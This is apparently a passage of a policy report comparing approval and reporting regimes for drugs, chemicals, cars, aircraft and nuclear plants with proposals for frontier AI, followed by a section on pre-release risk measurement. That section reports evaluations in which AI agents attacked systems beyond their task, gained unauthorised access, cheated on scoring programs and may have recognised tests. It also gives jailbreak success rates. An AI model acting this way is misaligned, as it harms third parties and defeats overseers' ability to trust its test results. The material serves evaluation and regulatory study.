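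Removing the ineffective drugs was harder than rating them. Manufacturers went to court, and the FDA faced a separate formal hearing for every product. In 1970, it issued rules that defined an adequate, well-controlled study and refused a hearing to any company without such evidence. By the end of 1971, it had dealt with dozens of requests and found none that justified a hearing. The FDA had taken eight years to turn the words "adequate and well-controlled" into a detailed rule. An AI regulator starting with vaguer words and fewer accepted methods could easily take longer.

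### Whether approval delays good drugs

The main objection to approval is that people suffer while they wait for a useful product. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole drop to the law. On this estimate, the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

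Drug discovery was slowing in other countries too, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the law caused the American slowdown. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain's fall shows what would have happened anyway, the American rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is a serious increase, but it accounts for much less than the whole sixfold decline.

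Defenders of the law reply that a count of new drugs includes those that did not work. By 1984, the FDA's review of drugs introduced from 1938 to 1962 had found that 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) were not effective. Patients lose nothing if such drugs never appear. Peltzman's result depends heavily on his assumption that doctors and patients could mostly spot useless drugs for themselves. But the evidence doctors had before 1962 was often no better than Goodrich's example of eight patients who "got along fine", and the FDA's review is good evidence against the assumption.

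The critics are right that delaying a drug's approval can kill people. Regulators have an incentive to overlook these deaths, because they get the blame when a dangerous drug they approved harms identifiable patients, but few families ever learn that a delayed drug could have saved their relative.

Approval does not have to be slow, however. Much of the delay had come from a shortage of staff, not from the approval requirement itself, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 years at most.

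Britain also found ways to cut delays. Hartley and Maynard (1982) surveyed drug companies about the costs of the Medicines Act and reported delays in starting clinical trials, which a scheme of exemptions had substantially reduced by the time their study came out. They thought the rules could be relaxed further and discussed returning to a voluntary system. The drug industry had founded their publisher, the Office of Health Economics, but their point about exemptions does not depend on that.

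Delay could matter more for AI than for drugs. A successful medicine may stay in use for decades, so 180 days is a small part of that time, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. But most users of a delayed model could keep using the previous one, whereas a patient with an otherwise untreatable disease has no substitute for a delayed drug. Delaying a model would do the most harm where it could do something valuable that no existing model can, such as finding security flaws before attackers do.

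### Whether approval suits frontier AI

The FDA already assesses some AI products. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, notes that the agency had cleared more than 800 medical devices that contain AI by May 2024. Each device has a stated medical use, so the assessor knows what to test. A general-purpose model can write software, give legal advice and answer questions about viruses, so it has no single use to test.

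In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. Some current US bills resemble this. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of the FDA's system would fit frontier AI badly, for four main reasons.

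An AI model is hard to define as a product. A drug company sells the same molecule it tested, but developers and customers keep changing a model after its assessment. The regulator could not approve every change, so it would have to decide which changes create a new product.

Experts also disagree about which disasters frontier AI could cause, so they cannot agree on a list of experiments that would rule them out. Before a drug trial, by contrast, researchers know to test for liver damage, even though they may not know how many patients will suffer it.

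AI risks can spread in ways that most drug risks do not. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, and a recall can stop the harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, or a model copies itself to outside computers, withdrawing the official version does not remove the copies. Testing before release is therefore less sufficient for AI, but mistakes at release are also more harmful, which supports checking earlier as much as it counts against checking.

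Finally, responsibility for an AI system is divided among companies. One may train the model, another adapt it and a third run it for the public. Many parties also handle a drug, but its manufacturer normally runs the trials, applies for approval and controls the label. Lawmakers would have to decide which AI company must apply for approval and what the others must tell it.

*Certified Safe* is more favourable to approval but does not recommend starting immediately. It lists three urgent priorities and four further steps that governments should seriously pursue before applying approval to frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell also leave open the option of introducing approval later. They expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods, and think this learning may be critical to choosing the right approach.

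## Chemicals, cars, aircraft and nuclear plants: four other routes

Medicines could be an exception, so this section looks at four other dangerous products. Industrial chemicals are the fairest test of whether reporting grows into approval, because the US law on them began by requiring advance notice and reports of dangers. It did not require a safety decision until 40 years later. US car makers still don't need government approval that a new car is safe to drive. Aircraft and nuclear plants needed approval almost from the start, and much of their incident reporting came decades later.

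### Notice without evidence under TSCA

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) covers industrial chemicals, such as solvents and the raw materials of plastics, while other laws cover drugs, food and pesticides. Under TSCA, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Until 2016, EPA could choose whether to review the notice, according to *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021), a guide written for Congress. If EPA did nothing, the company could begin production after the 90 days.

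The company had to send EPA any test results it already had, but it did not have to test the chemical. Tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Only about 15% of notices contained health or safety data, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. EPA predicted the missing data by comparing each new chemical with similar molecules that had already been tested. A 2001 study of these predictions for one group of chemicals found them highly accurate for harm to rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for algae growth.

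EPA had even less information about older chemicals. About 62,000 were already in use when it began its reviews in 1979, and their makers did not have to give notice. EPA could order tests only if it first found that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. It also had to show that the existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. The agency therefore often needed some evidence of danger before it could require tests. By 2005, after 26 years, it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

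TSCA required a company that learned of a substantial risk from its chemical to tell EPA immediately. But if the company's tests showed that the chemical was harmless, it generally didn't have to send in the results. By not testing, a company could legally avoid both the expense and the risk of finding a problem it would have to report. Not testing also left EPA without the reassuring results that would have improved its predictions.

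Restricting an old chemical was harder still. EPA had to prove an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome way of controlling it. In 1989, it banned many uses of asbestos, but a federal appeals court threw out parts of the ban in 1991 because EPA had not properly weighed the costs. GAO found that EPA had used its main power to restrict only five old chemicals or groups of chemicals, none after 1990.

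Still, by 2005 the advance notices had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11%. In over 1,600 cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after EPA officials said that they planned to restrict the chemical or demand tests. An AI agency that received notice of a planned release might have similar conversations with developers. But if it could only receive notices, it would have much less influence than EPA, because companies knew that EPA could restrict a new chemical until they produced data.

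EPA also tried voluntary testing. In 1984, a federal court ruled that the agency could not negotiate voluntary agreements with companies in place of the formal testing rules that TSCA called for. EPA switched to agreements it believed it could enforce, and used them for about 60 chemicals. In 1998, it found that 43% of the chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts had no public data on any of six basic properties. That year it invited companies to supply the missing information on about 2,800 chemicals. Seven years later, no company had agreed to supply it for about 300 of them.

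Belfield hopes that advance notice of AI training runs could lead to approval, partly through pressure to close loopholes. TSCA had well-known loopholes, and that pressure worked very slowly. GAO told Congress in *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) that changes to the law could make it more effective, and Congress passed the main reform 22 years later.

### What changed in 2016

The 2016 reform requires EPA to decide whether each new chemical poses an unreasonable risk before anyone can make it. If the agency has too little information to judge, it must prohibit or restrict the chemical until it has more. It can also order tests without first writing a regulation for each chemical. Yen and Bowers note that EPA may no longer consider costs when judging whether a risk is unreasonable, although it must still consider them when choosing how to restrict an existing chemical.

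EPA struggled with the extra work. From 2017 to 2022, it typically met its 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) attributed part of the delay to poor workforce planning. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 complained of late reviews. Some said delays gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. This matters because an old chemical may be more dangerous than its proposed replacement. A slow approval system for AI could have the same effect if it kept customers on older models with weaker safeguards.

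The number of applications should be less of a problem for AI. EPA received 192 notices about new chemicals in fiscal year 2024. Belfield estimates that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Each assessment would be much harder, though, and updates would add to the number of applications.

The reform is still in dispute. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would allow EPA to find an unreasonable risk only if the risk is "more likely than not" to occur. A 30% chance of serious harm might then not qualify. A Senate draft would also change how EPA reviews new chemicals, as Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reported in February. At a hearing in March, industry representatives and Republicans called the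 existing rules burdensome, and Democrats replied that EPA lacked the staff to carry out any overhaul, according to Bloomberg Law's *Republicans Deride ‘Burdensome’ EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews* (2026).

Some environmental groups want to leave the law alone because they think the 2016 changes have had too little time to work (Environmental Law Institute, *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026*, 2026). Congress also has to renew EPA's power to charge companies fees, which was due to expire at the end of September. Aidala thought in November that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but probably would not make larger changes (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

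### "No data, no market" in Europe

The EU had a similar backlog of about 100,000 chemicals that had been on sale before a 1981 cut-off date. It dealt with them by reversing the burden of proof. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, is headed "No data, no market". With some exceptions, a company may not make a substance in the EU or sell it there without registering it. The rule applies from one tonne a year, and companies must supply more data as the quantity rises. Old chemicals had to meet the rule in stages, with a final deadline in 2018.

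When a company registers a chemical under REACH, the European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete but does not approve the chemical. The agency examines only some files closely, and only the most dangerous substances need a separate authorisation for each use. A company can therefore register a chemical with poor data and go on selling it until somebody notices. The Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance, which explains the law to companies there, slightly overstates the requirement when it describes them as having to prove that their chemicals pose no hazard. The campaign group ClientEarth wants stronger data requirements and objects that the agency does not publish the names of companies that break their registration duties. As of August 2026, nobody expected major changes to REACH soon, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks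 with new regulatory factor* (2026).

Even so, REACH changed companies' incentives. Companies had little to gain from testing a chemical under the original TSCA because they could sell it untested, whereas REACH doesn't let them sell it without the required data. By 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

A "no data, no market" rule for AI would need an agreed list of data. Governments had already agreed internationally on the six basic properties to check first in chemicals, but they have no equivalent list for frontier models. Copying REACH now would probably produce long evaluation files that nobody knew how to judge, although a regulator would still learn more from them than from a bare notice.

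### Cars and self-certification

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. The government sets the safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet them. Nobody in government has to approve a car's safety before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars from dealers and tests them. If a car doesn't meet a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it and, under a 1974 amendment, repair it free of charge. In the EU, by contrast, a national authority has to approve each new type of car before sale.

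Self-certification depends on standards that produce the same result whoever runs the test. The 1966 act therefore requires standards "stated in objective terms". In 1972, a federal appeals court blocked a rule on airbags and other automatic protection until the government specified the crash-test dummy more precisely, because two laboratories could have crashed identical cars and got different results.

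Today's frontal crash standard shows how precise such a test can be. The car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour with belted dummies inside, and sensors record how sharply each dummy's head slows down. Engineers turn the recording into a score called the head injury criterion. If the deceleration is constant, the calculation is simple:

HIC = duration in seconds × (deceleration in multiples of gravity)^2.5

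A deceleration of 60 times gravity for 0.015 seconds gives a score of about 418, which is within the limit of 700 for an adult dummy. At 80 times gravity for the same time, the score is about 859, which fails. In a real crash the deceleration varies, so engineers look for the short interval that gives the highest score. The score is useful because researchers had linked it to actual head injuries. AI evaluations still lack an equally strong link to real harm.

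Even a precise test can mislead if the product behaves differently while being tested. Car makers need an EPA certificate for a car's emissions before they can sell it in the United States. Volkswagen obtained these certificates for years by fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. University researchers revealed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Neither self-certification nor approval offers much protection when a product can detect the test so easily.

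### What the Firestone failures changed

In August 2000, Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, because the tread could peel off at speed. NHTSA eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths in the United States. In 1998, an analyst at the insurer State Farm had told NHTSA of 21 cases, and in 1999 Ford had begun replacing the tyres in other countries. US law did not require Ford to report those replacements, and NHTSA did not open an investigation until May 2000.

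President Clinton signed a new law in response less than three months after the recall. It requires manufacturers to send NHTSA regular early-warning reports on deaths, injuries, property damage, customer complaints, warranty claims and their own field investigations, and to report safety recalls abroad. It also ordered NHTSA to write a tougher tyre standard and require a dashboard warning for low tyre pressure, but it kept self-certification.

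Even with more data, NHTSA could miss a serious defect. General Motors recalled millions of cars in 2014 because the ignition switch could slip out of position, turn off the engine and disable the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA had received early-warning reports about some of the crashes years earlier. One report included a Wisconsin state trooper's finding that linked the switch to the airbag failure, but NHTSA's staff overlooked that finding.

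### Crash reports for automated vehicles

NHTSA extended reporting to automated vehicles in June 2021 with an order to manufacturers and operators. The order covers crashes of self-driving vehicles, and more serious crashes of cars whose driver-assistance systems steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. NHTSA issued it under its power to investigate defects and did not have to write a full regulation first, which made the order quick to issue and easy to loosen. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer required them to report some less serious crashes involving driver assistance.

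The order does not require anyone to show that an automated vehicle is safe before it goes on the road. Some states fill part of the gap. California requires a permit for driverless cars, which gives the state a way to stop them quickly that crash reports alone do not. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Federal penalties came much later. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 and admitted that November to filing a false report.

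Cars also show how much experience a regulator may need before it can draw conclusions from incident counts. Human driving in the United States has recently led to about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, an operator of automated vehicles would need about 250 million miles of driving (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was below the human one. A large fleet can drive that far, and miles are a sensible measure of exposure, but AI models have no equally good measure.

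The larger difference is in how failures spread, which would make recalls less useful for AI. A defective car usually harms a few people at a time, so a regulator can order a recall after the first crashes, and the manufacturer knows which cars have the faulty part. With AI, the first serious failure might do far more damage than one crash, and stolen copies of a model would stay in use after a recall.

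### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

In the early 1920s, anyone could build an aeroplane in the United States and sell seats on it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for checking aircraft, licensing pilots and investigating accidents. Much of the aviation industry wanted the law because frequent crashes were scaring away customers and investors. The government certified its first aircraft design in March 1927. NASA's confidential reporting system started in 1976, 49 years later.

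A manufacturer now has to prove to the FAA that an aircraft's design meets the safety rules, using calculations, ground tests and test flights. If it succeeds, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design. The manufacturer then needs a production certificate to show that its factory can build the same aircraft every time, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. When a manufacturer modifies an old design, it can apply to amend the existing type certificate, and the FAA concentrates on what has changed.

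The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but their employer pays them and wants the certificate. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure.

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, but key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

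In October 2018, a false sensor reading caused MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to push down the nose of a Lion Air jet repeatedly, and the jet crashed into the Java Sea. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so two days after China.

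The crashes exposed failures both before and after approval. The certification process missed a dangerous system partly because Boeing controlled what the FAA knew about it. After the first crash, the FAA had a probable cause and a numerical estimate of the risk but did not use its power to ground the aircraft, so better reporting would not have changed that decision.

A reform Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who checks designs on its behalf, and managers face penalties for interfering with those employees. The agency must also review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical features. Congress did not end delegation. Doing so would have required the FAA to hire many specialists whom Boeing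 already employed.

An AI regulator would face a stronger version of this problem, because most experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them. It might have to rely on developers' staff for some tests, but the 737 MAX case suggests that it should at least choose which tests it will check itself and require developers to disclose major changes. Aircraft certification fits AI poorly in other ways. Engineers can calculate when a wing will break and check the result by bending a real wing until it does, but they have no comparable theory of when a language model will misbehave. Certifying a new airliner also takes five years or more in most cases, which is far too slow for frontier models.

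### Nuclear licensing before any accident

The US government kept control of nuclear technology after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors, but only with a construction permit and then an operating licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. No US commercial reactor existed yet, so the requirement was not a response to an accident at one. The technology had come from weapons and the government owned the fuel, so a licence was an obvious condition for letting companies in.

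The applicant must submit a safety analysis that describes the reactor, the accidents that could happen and the systems that would contain them. Belfield draws on this practice in proposing that AI developers submit a safety case before a large training run. A nuclear regulator, however, already knows much of the relevant physics and can check, for example, how fast fuel heats up without cooling water or how often a type of valve sticks.

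The commission also had to promote nuclear power, which gave it a reason to be lenient with applicants. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

### What Three Mile Island changed

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped, and studies have found no clear effect on public health.

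Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A valve of the same kind stuck open and the operators reduced the cooling, but the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they found the fault after about 20 minutes. The plant reported the event to the NRC, as required. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos warning that such an event could be much worse at higher power, but the company did not pass the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

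The NRC responded by creating an office to analyse reports from all plants and look for patterns. It also required plants to phone in serious events within an hour and installed direct telephone lines. From 1984, a new rule clarified which events needed a written report and what it had to contain. Plants now have one, four or eight hours to phone, depending on the event, and 60 days to send a written report on the causes and repairs.

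Companies also began inspecting one another. In December 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include staff from other plants to watch operators at work for about two weeks. INPO gives each plant a confidential grade, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. Companies had a strong reason to take part, because another bad accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

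But peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment, and top executives soon left. INPO had far more influence once the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

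Critics blame licensing for making nuclear power slow and expensive, and changes to safety requirements during construction did add years to some projects. But licensing only partly explains why the NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Demand for electricity had slowed and utilities were cancelling orders before Three Mile Island. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors.

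The nuclear comparison is attractive for AI because both technologies need large, expensive equipment that governments can find. Belfield points out that the AI chip industry is even more concentrated, with only one to three companies at many steps in the supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item. This makes it easier to monitor where companies train models, but it helps much less with controlling a finished model, which, unlike a reactor, thieves can copy.

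Three Mile Island also inspired the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that serious accidents are bound to happen. Wei and Heim apply the theory to general-purpose AI and conclude that checks before release can't replace reporting afterwards. The nuclear record supports their conclusion, because licensing did not prevent the accident and the regulator already had the reports that could have helped to prevent it.

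### Whether reporting normally leads to approval

| Sector | Which duty came first | What triggered the main change | Who carried the burden of proof | What regulators could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | In the US, advance notice and reports of substantial risks (1976); a required finding on each new chemical came in 2016 | Decades of complaints that EPA could not get data or restrict old chemicals | Mostly EPA before 2016; under REACH, companies must supply the data | Toxicity in standard tests, quantity produced, human exposure |
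| Cars | Standards, self-certification and defect notices (1966) | High road deaths in the 1960s; Firestone for early-warning reports | Makers certify their own cars; NHTSA has to show a violation or defect | Forces on crash-test dummies, braking distance, deaths per mile |
| Aircraft | Certification (1926); confidential incident reporting came in 1976 | Frequent crashes and lost business in the 1920s; the 737 MAX for the 2020 reform | Manufacturers | Structural strength, flight performance, failure rates of parts |
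| Nuclear plants | Licensing (1954); central analysis of event reports came after 1979 | Private companies' entry into a government technology; Three Mile Island for reporting | Applicants and plant operators | Temperature, pressure, radiation, failure rates of parts |

These four cases give little support to the claim that reporting normally leads to approval. Chemicals fit it best, but accumulated incident reports played little part in the 2016 reform. Environmental groups wanted a stronger law, and companies wanted one predictable federal system. NHTSA has received reports of car defects for decades, but Congress has not replaced self-certification. For aircraft and nuclear plants, as for medicines, approval came before reporting.

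These cases are consistent with a more modest claim. Bommasani and colleagues argue that reporting can help governments update the powers they already have and find out where they need new ones. Firestone and Three Mile Island both led to better rules in industries that already had a capable regulator with legal authority. In both cases, however, a disaster prompted the change after earlier warnings had failed to. Five industries, all famous partly because of their accidents, are too few to prove a general law, but they do show that a government that wants an approval requirement can't count on reporting to produce one.

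The state of an industry when Congress first regulates it may matter more. Congress required approval for aircraft and nuclear power when those industries were small or did not yet exist. By the time it regulated chemicals and cars, large companies were already selling thousands of products, and it chose lighter duties. The 1938 drug law is an exception, since it put a check on an established industry after a mass poisoning. Frontier AI developers already sell widely used models, so lawmakers would have to decide how to treat those as well as future ones. TSCA exempted chemicals already on the market, and four decades later EPA had tested or restricted very few of them.

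## Measuring the risk of an AI model before release

Developers and outside testers measure parts of an AI model's risk separately, and they can measure some parts much better than others. AI has no single score like the one crash tests give for head injuries.

### Five parts of risk

The risk of a model depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards hold, how widely people will use it and how severe the harm would be. For accidents involving AI agents, a rough formula is:

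expected harm = uses × chance of misbehaviour per use × chance that safeguards fail × average severity

A model's capabilities limit how severe the harm can be, since an agent that can't find software flaws is unlikely to break into a hospital's computers. The risk of deliberate misuse depends on how likely a user is to ask for dangerous help, rather than how likely the model is to misbehave, and the model's capabilities determine how useful that help is.

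Errors in these estimates also multiply. If each of the four terms is typically wrong by a factor of ten and the errors are independent, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about 100.

Testers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Scores can be too high if the model finds the answers online, or too low if it gets poor tools or too little time. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research, relying mainly on information from Anthropic. That information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

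Tests of tendencies measure what a model does without being asked. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would attack computers outside its task. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole environment, so the attacks harmed nobody. In an earlier AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

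People test a model's safeguards by trying to break them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's refusal to help with chemical or biological weapons. The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra are 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, and those for Google's Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7% and 6.2%.

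A determined attacker will try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attacker has an even chance of succeeding after about 50 attempts if *p* is 1.4%, and after about 12 if it is 5.7%. A developer can lower the chance of success by banning suspicious accounts, while a skilled attacker can raise it by learning from each failure. Skill varies a lot. By Gray Swan's figures, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in its public competitions ever broke a model's safeguards.

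Before a model's release, nobody can observe how widely people will use it. A developer can extrapolate from its previous model, but customers may connect the new one to tools the developer didn't foresee. Some of the riskiest use also happens inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents (those that act against their developer's intentions) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model at its public release.

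Severity is mostly a matter of judgement, because nobody can cause a catastrophe as an experiment. Assessors write threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a disaster could happen, and estimate the damage. The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) depends on eight claims, including that the company's threat models are sufficient. If the threat models leave out a route to disaster, good test results on the other routes won't reveal it. Qiao and colleagues accept that the conditions that could trigger the most catastrophic risks remain poorly understood. Past incidents are some guide to smaller harms, but gaps in reporting distort any rates that regulators estimate from them.

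### Why a clean test proves little about rare failures

Suppose testers run a model *n* times and it never fails. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

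After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 uses. If people use the model a million times a day, the test result is compatible with as many as 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but 3,000 trials can't show that.

| Clean independent trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
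|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Lowering the bound to one failure a year would take more than a billion trials with no failures. That much certainty is unnecessary for mistakes in restaurant bookings, but one failure a year is far too many if each could kill thousands of people.

Trials are often not independent, because testers write a limited number of scenarios and repeat each one. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 25 scenarios with 120 repeats each. A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 233 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1.3%, or 13,000 failures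 a day. If all repeats of a scenario have the same result, the trials provide only as much information as 25 independent ones, and the bound is about 11%.

Agents can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating on a task spreads. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that had earlier seen cheating succeed were also more likely to cheat on a new problem: 70% did, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier submissions. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they fail in a group.

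The upper bound applies only to the conditions of the test, and customers give models longer tasks and different tools. Testers also may not know what conditions they have created. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Some models also show signs of recognising tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

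### A biology trial with 153 novices

One way to make a test realistic is to give people the model and watch what they achieve. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to have only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

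The trial's main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did this, so the trial found no sign that AI helped people finish. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could explain that difference. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps in the procedures.

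This is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chances.

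The trial may also have been easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and models without the usual safety filters. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models are now far out of date, so the trial can't settle how much help a 2026 model would give.

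### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, Gray Swan published results from a test of "reward hacking", which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

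| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

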